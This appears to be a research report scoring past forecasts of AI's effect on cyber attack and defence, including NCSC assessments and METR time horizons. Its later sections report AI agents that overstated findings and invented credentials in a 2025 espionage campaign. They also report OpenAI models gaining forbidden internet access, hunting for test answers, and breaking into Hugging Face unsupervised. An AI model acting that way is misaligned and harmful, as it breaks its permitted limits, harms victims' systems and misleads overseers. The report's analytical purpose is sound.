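The severity rating may still have been slightly too pessimistic, because a promising way to decide what to fix first already existed. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System uses machine learning to estimate which flaws attackers will exploit. Buchanan and colleagues report that it cut the number of flaws a defender had to address by 76%, compared with an older severity scale, for the same level of security. Because attackers exploit so few of the recorded flaws, predicting which ones they will exploit could be more useful than describing better how bad each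 flaw would be.

They gave detection a low rating because they thought better models would mostly help defenders keep pace with a growing number of attacks. They also gave an example of how a fix for false alarms can create a new vulnerability. The security company Cylance had a machine-learning detector that wrongly blocked some video games, so it added a second model to let approved games through. Outside researchers then found that nearly 90% of malicious files got past the product if they contained a piece of text from a popular game.

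The overall forecast was that machine learning would bring incremental gains, "barring major ML breakthroughs". A technology counted as transformative if it lastingly reduced the number of threats that need a human response or meaningfully changed how people work. AI scanning has not reduced that number so far, since it has given people more flaws to deal with. But it has meaningfully changed how people work at companies such as Microsoft, which now fixes far more flaws each month than it did a year ago.

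Strictly, the forecast wasn't wrong, because Musser and Garriott had made an exception for a major breakthrough, and language models were one. But they gave no probability for a breakthrough, so a reader in 2021 couldn't tell whether one was a remote possibility or quite likely within five years. They got the order right, but they expected the gains in finding flaws to come from deep-learning fuzzers and reinforcement learning, not language models.

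Their reasoning about investigation has held up better. They didn't expect machine learning to take over all of an analyst's work in the short or medium term, because responding to an attack is a continuous process that is hard to divide into separate problems. Five years later, AI agents do well on Splunk's investigation questions, where the problem has already been divided up, but badly when they have to hunt through raw logs. That is the pattern their argument predicts, although stronger models may since have narrowed the gap.

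### Tammet's two comparisons

In his 2021 chapter on autonomous defence, Tammet compares defending a network with attacking one and with driving a car. He thinks attacking is simpler to automate than defending.

An attacker can use automation to try more break-ins on more systems or to join existing tools into one longer process, and one success may be enough. A defender has to watch for every kind of attack from a huge number of possible attackers, and must closely understand the organisation's people, systems and business. Tammet doesn't claim that software could replace a skilled attacker either. He describes the most advanced automated attacks of the time as complicated scripts that people had written with detailed knowledge of their targets.

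He mentions only in passing what this implies for scanning. Scanning for vulnerabilities is one of an attacker's most important methods, and a defender's scanner does much the same job. If attack is easier to automate because it can concentrate on a few weaknesses, then searching for weaknesses should be easier to automate than watching for every possible intrusion. The evidence to late 2026 supports that order. Machines can search code for days without help, while software closes only some narrow kinds of alert without a person.

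It is less clear whether attack as a whole is easier to automate. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives a newer argument for the same conclusion, based on cost. The most capable AI takes a lot of computing power to run, so defenders may be unable to afford to use it on everything they own, while attackers can spend heavily on a single part. This is a reason to expect attackers to have an advantage, but it is not evidence from measurement. Software owners also have an advantage, because they can search their code and fix it before releasing it. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed about the same, which gives no sign that either side has gained an advantage.

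Tammet also made a smaller prediction that has held up very well. He expected AI-written text to increase the amount of clever phishing, and listed phishing detection among the jobs that would benefit from better analysis of natural language. Sorting reported phishing emails is now the clearest case of AI triage that closes some alerts without review. This was not obvious at the time, because research he noted had found neural networks worse than simpler decision trees at learning which alerts interest an analyst.

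The second comparison is about fully replacing a human specialist. Tammet thought it impossible to say when this would happen, but speculated that it would come after the large-scale deployment of fully autonomous cars, because a driver's surroundings and tasks vary less than those of someone defending a network.

By his strict standard, neither has happened. A fully autonomous, or "level 5", car can drive itself wherever a person could. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen. No SOC has shown that it can do without its specialists. The forecast is therefore still open, and it will fail only if software replaces defenders before cars reach level 5.

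That could happen, because cars face delays from more than variety. A mistake on the road can kill someone, regulators have to approve the vehicle, and a manufacturer has to build each one. A company can install new security software on thousands of networks in a week. So cars could be the easier technical problem and still reach large-scale use later. The comparison would be much easier to score if it used capability dates for both defence and driving.

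Tammet's explanation of why defence is hard was about half right. He said that it takes a lot of specific knowledge about the organisation, creativity, psychology and teamwork, which don't suit machine learning. The need for specific knowledge is still a serious obstacle, as Banstola and colleagues found in a university SOC. Language models have weakened the rest of his explanation, since they can now write a plausible account of what an intruder was trying to do.

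### Four assessors and 541 skills

*Automation of Cybersecurity Work* (Varga, Sommestad and Brynielsson, 2023), a study by researchers in Sweden, is the most systematic attempt to rank cybersecurity jobs. It uses a US government framework that divides the field into 52 roles and lists what each requires. Its picture of AI is older than its publication date, since it describes computers as still unable to summarise texts adequately.

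Four assessors scored 541 skills and abilities from the framework. One specialised in cybersecurity research and another in decision support systems. The third was a military officer studying for a doctorate in computer science, and the fourth was a lawyer who specialised in cyber operations. They gave each item a score from 1 (easy to automate) to 5 (hard) on four criteria:

- **Creativity.** A 1 means there is one natural way to do the task. A 5 means it may call for options that nobody has thought of before.
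- **Social interaction.** This runs from none to sensitive, changing conversations with people.
- **Physical work.** A 1 means the task takes place entirely inside a computer.
- **Existing data.** A 1 means there are plenty of good records to learn from, and a 5 means there are few or none.

The assessors practised on 30 items and discussed their differences before scoring the whole list, but they still often disagreed. The correlations between their scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.76 and averaged 0.45, where 1 means the scores rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated.

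The average of four people's judgments is more reliable than any one of them. If their errors are independent, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average as 4r / (1 + 3r), where r is the average correlation. With r = 0.45, that is 1.8 / 2.35, or about 0.77, which is respectable. But averaging can't remove a mistake that all four share, such as a wrong idea of what will be difficult for computers.

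Varga and colleagues didn't know how the obstacles would combine, so they tried five formulas. If k₁ to k₄ are the four scores, with k₄ for data, the formulas are:

1. The sum, k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + k₄, which ranks items in the same order as the mean.
2. The sum of 2 raised to each score, so that each extra point counts twice as much as the one before.
3. The product, k₁ × k₂ × k₃ × k₄, so that several obstacles together are much worse than one.
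4. The sum of the first three scores after lowering any that exceed k₄, on the theory that plentiful data makes the other obstacles easier.
5. The highest of the four scores, on the theory that one serious obstacle is enough.

One item on the list is the ability to run vulnerability scans and recognise vulnerabilities. The assessors' average scores for it were 2.0 for creativity, 1.0 for social interaction, 1.0 for physical work and 2.5 for data. The mean of these scores is 1.6 and their product is 5.0. The table compares this item with two others.

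| Skill or ability | Creativity | Social | Physical | Data | Mean | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running vulnerability scans and recognising vulnerabilities | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Configuring and using firewalls, intrusion detection and similar tools | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Analysing strategic guidance that needs clarification | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 56.6 |

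Analysing strategic guidance is less than twice as hard to automate as running a scan when difficulty is calculated by the mean, but eleven times as hard when it is calculated by the product. The choice of formula changes the size of the gap but not the order of the tasks, and Varga and colleagues found much the same across all the roles.

In the first two rows, the assessors thought scanning needed slightly less creativity than intrusion detection but had slightly less data to learn from. These differences cancel out, and all five formulas give the two items the same result. Based on these scores, there was no reason to expect either to be automated first.

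### Monitoring slightly ahead

Whole roles did come out differently. Varga and colleagues set the easiest role, database administrator, to 1.00 and expressed the others relative to it. These are the roles nearest to monitoring and scanning, with the easiest and hardest roles for comparison:

| Role | Average of five formulas | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database administrator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
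| Cyber defence analyst | 1.45 | 1.22 | 2.18 |
| Secure software assessor | 1.47 | 1.24 | 2.18 |
| Cyber defence incident responder | 1.49 | 1.25 | 2.21 |
| Vulnerability assessment analyst | 1.77 | 1.37 | 3.06 |
| Cyber legal advisor | 3.16 | 1.84 | 7.25 |

The cyber defence analyst, who does most of the monitoring, ranked seventh easiest to automate of the 52 roles. The secure software assessor, who looks for weaknesses in code, was almost level. The vulnerability assessment analyst, who looks for weaknesses in an organisation's systems, came nineteenth. The ranking therefore slightly favours monitoring being automated first, but automation has not happened in that order.

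The gap between the two roles is partly explained by the study counting every skill in a role equally. Varga and colleagues mention a survey at two large security conferences, where people rated running scans and recognising vulnerabilities as the most important skills for vulnerability assessment, and deceiving people as less important. Deceiving people is much harder to automate than scanning, but it affected the role's score just as much. Weighting the skills by importance would probably have made the gap smaller.

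The bottom of the ranking is more believable than the top. Legal advisers and executives came out as hardest to automate under every formula, because their work combines responsibility, negotiation and a shortage of similar cases. Database administration came out as the most exposed computing job, but an earlier and much better-known study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne found it among the safest. That study used similar obstacles to rank occupations in general, and gave database administrators only a 3% probability of automation, compared with 21% for a group of jobs that included information security analysts.

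Varga and colleagues also asked what share of the skills software could handle if technology reached a given level on each criterion. The share was 19% at level 2 on all four criteria. At level 3 on all four, it was 61% overall and 83% for the category covering operating and maintaining systems. They thought the technology of the time fell between these two levels.

The corresponding figure for the "Protect and Defend" category was 82%. That category includes both the cyber defence analyst and the vulnerability assessment analyst, so we can't use the figure to predict which would be automated first. The percentages also count skills without weighting them by time. A skill that fills half of an analyst's week counts the same as one used twice a year, so 82% of skills could easily be 50% or 95% of the work.

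### Was creativity the obstacle?

Varga and colleagues concluded that creativity and the availability of data mattered most. To see why, suppose that technology could meet every requirement on three of the criteria but reached only level 1 on the fourth. The share of skills that software could handle would be:

- 87% if the weak point was physical work
- 18% if it was social interaction
- 3% if it was creativity
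- 2% if it was data

On this evidence, a machine without creativity could do almost nothing in cybersecurity. The assessors' scores for creativity and data also had a correlation of 0.73, so it is hard to tell which was the real obstacle. Tasks that call for new ideas usually have few past examples.

Language models have weakened this part of the theory. They advanced first on the social criterion, where the study's example of level 3, writing a summary of a conversation, is now routine. Software then began to find flaws that experts had missed, which had long seemed to be one of the most creative jobs in security. It became good at this before it could reliably dismiss harmless alerts, which usually takes no originality.

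Creativity became less of an obstacle where a machine could test its own ideas. But none of the four criteria covers whether anyone can check the machine's answer or what happens if it is wrong.

Varga and colleagues came close to this point in their conclusion. They observed that recent creative advances in AI had depended either on past cases with known answers or on ways to create new data, such as having machines compete against each other. A program that can be made to crash on demand is another way to create such data. If they had scored the skills on that basis, scanning would probably have scored much higher.

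The assessors also scored none of the 589 kinds of knowledge that the framework lists as required for the roles, an omission that turned out to matter a great deal. They assumed that knowledge is fairly easy to put into a computer, which is true of knowledge in manuals but not of unwritten local knowledge, such as the fact that students at a particular university often run their own devices. The data criterion has held up better than creativity and captures some of this problem, but a shortage of past examples is different from a fact that nobody has written down.

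### A market forecast and a poll

Other predictions gave a year but had less support. The market research company ABI Research, in a press release from around 2017 titled *Automation Advances Cybersecurity in the Artificial Intelligence Race but Challenges Remain*, expected automation to reach certificates and privilege management before critical functions such as incident response. Certificates are digital documents that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website, and privilege management controls what each account can do. Both are routine administration, and a mistake in either is usually easier to reverse than a wrong decision during an attack.

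The predicted order seems right, since fewer than half of the organisations in the SANS survey had automated incident response by 2026. The predicted date can't be scored, because ABI Research expected automation to reach "critical mass" within four years but didn't define the term. Judged by sales, that could have happened in 2021, but a sceptic could argue that it still hasn't.

Around the end of 2020, the security company Trend Micro polled 500 IT directors, managers and other technology executives, all of them British according to Digitalisation World's *IT leaders fearful for their jobs*. TechHQ's *Could AI replace cybersecurity pros by 2030?* reports that 41% believed AI would replace their own role by 2030, while 9% were confident it would not. Infosecurity Magazine reports that nearly a third thought AI would one day automate all cybersecurity, with little need for people.

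These percentages show how many respondents held each view, not the probability of the event, and half of the respondents were in neither the 41% nor the 9%. The respondents ran IT departments, and few of them probably spent their days sorting alerts. IT Services Hungary reports that only 19% expected attackers' use of AI to become commonplace by 2025, which is surprisingly few compared with the 41% who expected AI to be doing an executive's job by 2030.

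With four years left, the 41% could still be right. But an IT director negotiates budgets, manages staff and takes the blame for failures, and the expert panel put such roles among the hardest to automate. Trend Micro's own technical director, Bharat Mistry, disagreed with the more pessimistic respondents and expected the profession to adapt. If AI does replace large numbers of security workers by 2030, it will probably start with those who sort alerts.

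### The scores

| Forecast | Order | Date | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARPA, 2016: expert-level analysis and repair by machine | None given | None given; analysis took about nine years, and repair is incomplete | Sound as a proof of principle, but later systems also needed language models |
| ABI Research, about 2017: routine administration before incident response | Probably right | Too vague to score | None given |
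| Buchanan and colleagues, 2020: phishing before finding flaws | Right | Roughly right, but "near term" is vague | Open on whether ordinary automation is enough; mostly wrong about the need for victims' data |
| Trend Micro's respondents, 2020: AI replaces IT leaders | None given | Open until 2030 | None given |
| Musser and Garriott, 2021: finding flaws gains more than detection | Right | Too cautious, but with an exception for breakthroughs | Wrong about the technology, right about investigation |
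| Tammet, 2021: attack before defence | Right for finding flaws; unproven in general | None given | Largely right |
| Tammet, 2021: driverless cars before replacing defenders | Open | None given | Plausible, but leaves out other causes of delay |
| Varga and colleagues, 2023: defence analysts slightly before vulnerability analysts | Probably wrong | None given | Right about data, mostly wrong about creativity |

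Several forecasters correctly predicted the order in which tasks would be automated without foreseeing what language models would do. A plausible explanation is that the order depends mostly on slow-changing features of the tasks, such as whether a machine can check its answer and how much local knowledge it needs, while the timing depends on the technology, which changed very quickly after 2020. If so, an old argument about which task comes first can still be useful long after its dates have stopped being useful.

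The sample is small, though, and vague claims are easier to score as correct. Only ABI Research and Trend Micro's respondents named a deadline, and nobody gave a probability. A 2021 forecast of a 30% chance that AI would find flaws at an expert level by 2026 would have been more informative than one that called the gains incremental, even though AI did reach that level.

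## How accurate have official two-year forecasts been?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published forecasts in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026 of how AI would affect cyberattacks over about the next two years. These forecasts are easier to score than most made before 2023, because they have dates, deadlines and standard words for probability.

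The first two assessments were mostly right about what attackers would use AI for, but too cautious about how soon AI could work without people. In May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027. Fourteen months later, AI agents broke into a company with nobody directing them. The NCSC didn't define "advanced" or "fully automated", so it is unclear whether this attack makes the forecast wrong.

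### What "unlikely" means

British intelligence analysts express probability with a standard set of terms called the probability yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these ranges:

| Term | Approximate probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
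| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The government prefers words to percentages because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgements that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. The ranges those words stand for have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 7% has to round it.

"Unlikely" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. The midpoint of its official range is 30%, so if a well-calibrated analyst calls ten events unlikely, about three should happen, and a single one happening is poor evidence of bad forecasting. Although 30% is a reasonable reading of the word, the analyst may have had a different number in mind. Dhami (2018) found that analysts express uncertainty in a wide variety of ways and may use some phrases differently from the official list.

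The government has a separate scale for confidence (high, moderate or low), which covers how good the evidence is and how quickly the subject is changing. Confidence ratings would have been useful for forecasts about AI, but the NCSC attached none to the judgements in its first two assessments.

### January 2024: help with deception, less with breaking in

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the next two years. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

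| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less skilled attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and tools for using flaws | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
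| Moving to other machines on the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The entry "Realistic possibility of uplift" doesn't fit the scale and can't be ranked against the others, because it gives the chance of a gain rather than its size.

The NCSC expected AI to help most with deceiving people and handling stolen data. It expected that searching for vulnerabilities, writing malware and moving through a network would still rely on human expertise in the near term. It thought it highly likely that only attackers with good training data, expertise and money would be able to use AI in sophisticated ways, and said that "more advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025".

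That last judgement, limited to the period "before 2025", covered only eleven months, so it was less bold than it looks in a two-year forecast. It seems to have been right, since the best-documented early case of a largely automated attack dates from September 2025.

The NCSC also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which it defined as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. It warned that such a breakthrough could affect the development of zero-day attacks but, like Musser and Garriott in 2021, didn't say how likely a breakthrough was.

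### May 2025: people stay in the loop

In January 2024, the NCSC predicted that AI would bring only limited gains in finding vulnerabilities. But sixteen months later, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it judged that the most significant development was highly likely to come from AI-assisted work on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

This is the closest the NCSC came to a forecast about automated scanning, which attackers and defenders both use. It has held up well, because the number of flaws found with AI surged in 2026. But the NCSC didn't explain why it had changed its view. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* ask analysts to state how their key judgements differ from those they published earlier. An explanation would have helped readers judge whether the new view was based on better evidence.

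The NCSC's main judgement about automation was that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027. It then wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", which is a much stronger forecast. "Unlikely" leaves a 25% to 35% chance that such attacks arrive, while the second statement contains no probability word and leaves no chance.

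The deadline is also unclear. In early December 2026, the forecast has less than four weeks left if "to 2027" means the start of that year, and more than a year left if it means the end.

The NCSC also warned, sensibly, that "technical surprise is likely", but this forecast can't be scored for accuracy because almost any development in AI will surprise someone.

### What people did in the 2025 espionage campaign

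The first serious test came in September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out cyberattacks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

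Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The agents examined the targets, found weaknesses, broke in, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data. People chose the targets and set up the system that coordinated the agents. They also approved the move from examining a target to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take.

In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes; in another, the agents worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied at most about 14% of the working time in either example (10 of 70 minutes, or 20 of 140). But those minutes included the decisions to break in and to steal particular data, so working time is a poor measure of how much the campaign depended on people.

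The operators also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as credentials that didn't work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attack catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit, also describes human operators using the agents to automate their work.

The campaign supports the May 2025 forecast, because skilled people were still making the important decisions. It fits the January 2024 forecast less well. The NCSC predicted then that the most capable states would make minimal gains in moving through a network, but within two years agents were doing most of that work for a state-sponsored group.

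The NCSC had also expected good training data to remain crucial up to 2025. But the group didn't need its own training data, because it used a commercial model along with mostly open-source security tools. Buchanan and colleagues had made a similar mistake about data in 2020. The NCSC's assumption about breakthroughs doesn't account for the error either, since a commercial coding agent is not the society-changing system that the NCSC had described.

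One campaign can't show how much AI was helping state attackers on average, though. Only Anthropic could see most of the evidence, and it inferred how the work was divided largely from the number and pace of requests. The 80% to 90% figure is therefore a rough estimate.

### What people did in the Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems, taken credentials and reached some private datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

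Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it. It could tell from the more than 17,000 attack events in its logs that software was doing the work, but not whether someone elsewhere was approving each important step.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its own models broke in during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI staff had given the models difficult tasks and reduced their safeguards so that the results would show their full capabilities. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it, searched other companies' systems for answers to the test, and ended up inside Hugging Face's.

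OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". According to its technical report, OpenAI didn't intend these actions, which were a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. The table compares the two cases.

| Decision or task | Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Hugging Face incident, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the original task | The group's operators | OpenAI staff, for a test |
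| Choosing the victim | The operators | AI agents |
| Finding a way in | Mostly AI agents | AI agents |
| Approving the break-in | The operators | Nobody |
| Approving the use of stolen credentials | The operators | Nobody |
| Choosing what to take | AI agents proposed, the operators approved | AI agents |

The NCSC had predicted that attacks would need skilled people, but these agents worked without their help. People at OpenAI had chances to stop the agents, but they did not help with the attack. Earlier in July, the agents' activity had caused an outage in an internal service, and staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests without understanding everything that had happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs.

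OpenAI has an interest in how the public sees its models and its mistakes, but its account matches the victim's on the central point, and the security company CrowdStrike helped check its findings.

The incident also shows how far automated defence had advanced. Hugging Face's AI triage system connected the signals that revealed the intrusion, and its staff then used AI agents to analyse the attack log in hours rather than the usual days. People closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists. The attacking agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

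Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that safeguards on leading commercial models blocked parts of the defenders' analysis because the work involved malicious code. The attacking agents didn't have this problem. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Even at a company that knows a great deal about AI, the defence still relied on people, while the attack ran without them.

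### Was it advanced, and was it fully automated?

A useful definition of "fully automated" is that, once the agents are running, nobody chooses the victim or approves any step. The Hugging Face incident meets this definition, but the espionage campaign doesn't. The definition also fits the NCSC's wording, which was about whether skilled people had to stay in the loop. A stricter definition, in which nobody even sets the original task, would exclude the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI's staff started the test. It would be less useful because it would exclude almost everything else too, since somebody has to switch the software on.

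Whether the attack was "advanced" is harder to judge. In January 2024, the NCSC associated advanced operations with highly capable states and gave advanced malware as an example. OpenAI reports that its agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws in its own systems and in Hugging Face's. Most security specialists would call that advanced. Elastic, which sells detection software, calls the path of the attack "familiar" and says its existing rules cover this kind of behaviour. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an intruder can enter through a new flaw and then use well-known techniques.

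The answer also depends on whether an advanced attack has to stay hidden. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, which would be a failure for a state that wanted to spy on a company for a year.

The incident may not even count as an attack. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The NCSC was assessing threats from hostile states and criminals, not accidents during tests. However, its forecast was about the development of such attacks, and if agents can do this by accident, someone with similar models could presumably make them do it on purpose.

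The forecast still seems to hold narrowly for hostile attackers, based on the public record, but the claim that skilled people would need to stay involved seems to have been wrong. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed may need very little skill once the model is good enough.

### What the NCSC has seen since

The NCSC's later publications suggest that most real attacks are less sophisticated than the one on Hugging Face. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

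In November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used agent software designed for authorised testing, often with cheap models that anyone can download. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave them only what a typical attacker could already get. The agents were faster and more thorough than people, but noisy and easy to detect.

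These observations support a May 2025 judgement that AI was highly likely to improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of threat. They also fit the view that hostile attackers haven't yet managed a fully automated advanced attack. But the NCSC can report only attacks that somebody has noticed, and advanced attacks are the most likely to go unnoticed.

The NCSC changed its tone again on December 1, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just broken through a simulated company network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute, that had no security team defending it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability", but not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

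The NCSC added that an organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was likely to be out of date. That would include any analysis that relied on the NCSC's own forecast of May 2025. The NCSC also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks. "Possible" isn't on the yardstick and "likely" starts at 55%, so the phrase doesn't give a clear probability. A blog post doesn't have to follow the rules for formal assessments, but this wording will make the forecast harder to score.

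Another official warning from 2026 has a similar weakness. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it wrote (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The marked rise in attacks began about three months later, but it is unclear whether that counts as a fundamental transformation.

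### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. If f is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (f − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Reading "unlikely" as 0.30, the forecast about fully automated advanced attacks scores:

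- (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if such an attack happened
- (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it didn't

The score depends more on the verdict than on which probability in the range is used. At 25% the two scores would be 0.56 and 0.06, and at 35% they would be 0.42 and 0.12. Changing the probability therefore moves the score by at most 0.14, while changing the verdict at 30% moves it by 0.40. A clear definition of "advanced" would have reduced the uncertainty in the score more than a precise probability would.

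The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecaster who says f can expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

which is lowest when f equals p. It also takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. If the true chance was 30%, a forecaster who said exactly that would expect a score of 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Six of the NCSC's judgements are clear enough to score roughly. The numbers are midpoints of the official ranges, and the outcomes are judgements as of December 2026.

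| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024: more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | 0.30 | No well-documented case | 0.09 |
| May 2025: AI improves existing techniques rather than creating new kinds of threat | 0.85 | Yes, so far | 0.02 |
| May 2025: finding and exploiting flaws is the most significant development | 0.85 | Probably | 0.02 |
| May 2025: more kinds of attacker get AI tools for breaking in | 0.85 | Yes | 0.02 |
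| May 2025: universal access to AI for defence by 2027 | 0.025 | No | Below 0.01 |
| May 2025: fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks to 2027 | 0.30 | Disputed | 0.09 or 0.49 |

The average is 0.04 if the disputed attack didn't happen and 0.11 if it did. Both are much better than 0.25, but they make the NCSC's record look stronger than it is. Some of these questions were easy. For example, almost anyone could have predicted that not every organisation would have AI defences within two years. The evidence for two of the successes also comes largely from the NCSC itself.

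The table also leaves out the most confident forecast of January 2024, that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of attacks over two years. This is probably true, but there is no consistent count of attacks to check it against. According to Martin, nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes in September 2026. If the forecast were false, it would score 0.95 (0.975 squared), and the average score of the seven forecasts would rise to between 0.17 and 0.23.

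The direction of the errors may be more useful than the average. The NCSC underestimated how much AI would help in searching for flaws and moving through networks, and it overestimated the need for skilled people. In all three cases, it was too cautious about what AI could do by itself. Three related errors by one agency don't prove a lasting bias, but they are a reason to read "unlikely" in its next forecast about AI autonomy as closer to even odds. The NCSC's autumn assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028, so it is too early to score.

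### How much of this was about defence?

All eight key judgements in the NCSC's January 2024 forecast concerned attackers. The NCSC noted that AI could improve the detection and triage of attacks, but gave no probability or date. It said more work was needed to understand how far better defence would limit the threat.

Two of the NCSC's six key judgements in May 2025 concerned how well defenders would keep pace. The NCSC thought there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that kept up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that didn't, because it saw only a remote chance of universal access to AI for defence by 2027. The forecast about access would be right whether 5% or 95% of organisations had such tools, so it doesn't help estimate when they will be adopted.

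Neither assessment forecast when software would triage alerts, investigate an intrusion or repair a flaw without a person. The NCSC's record provides some evidence about scanning, where its earlier forecast was too low, but almost none about monitoring. The closest evidence on monitoring is a later warning from David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. Martin reports that in autumn 2026 Chismon thought ideas for autonomous AI defence weren't yet mature enough to rely on and expected attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term.

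## Can timelines be projected from the length of tasks AI can do?

The length of security tasks that AI can complete has doubled every few months since late 2024, and extending that trend gives a rough date for when AI will complete much longer ones. This method works best for finding and exploiting software flaws, which involves separate tasks with clear results. Even there, reasonable choices about how to test the AI can move the date by a year or more. The method is poorly suited to monitoring, because monitoring is continuous and much of it consists of very short decisions.

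METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the method in March 2025, mainly for software work. Security researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI, soon adopted it.

### How to measure a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it:

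1. Skilled people attempt each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools. Each agent gets six tries at every task.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that links the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
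4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits a trend.

If t is the length of a task, h the time horizon and b a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve in step 3 is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

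The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

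### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

h(T) = h0 × 2^((T − T0)/d)

where h0 is the horizon at the starting date T0, h(T) is the horizon at a later date T, and d is the doubling time. To find how long it takes to reach a given horizon h, rearrange the formula:

T − T0 = d × log2(h/h0)

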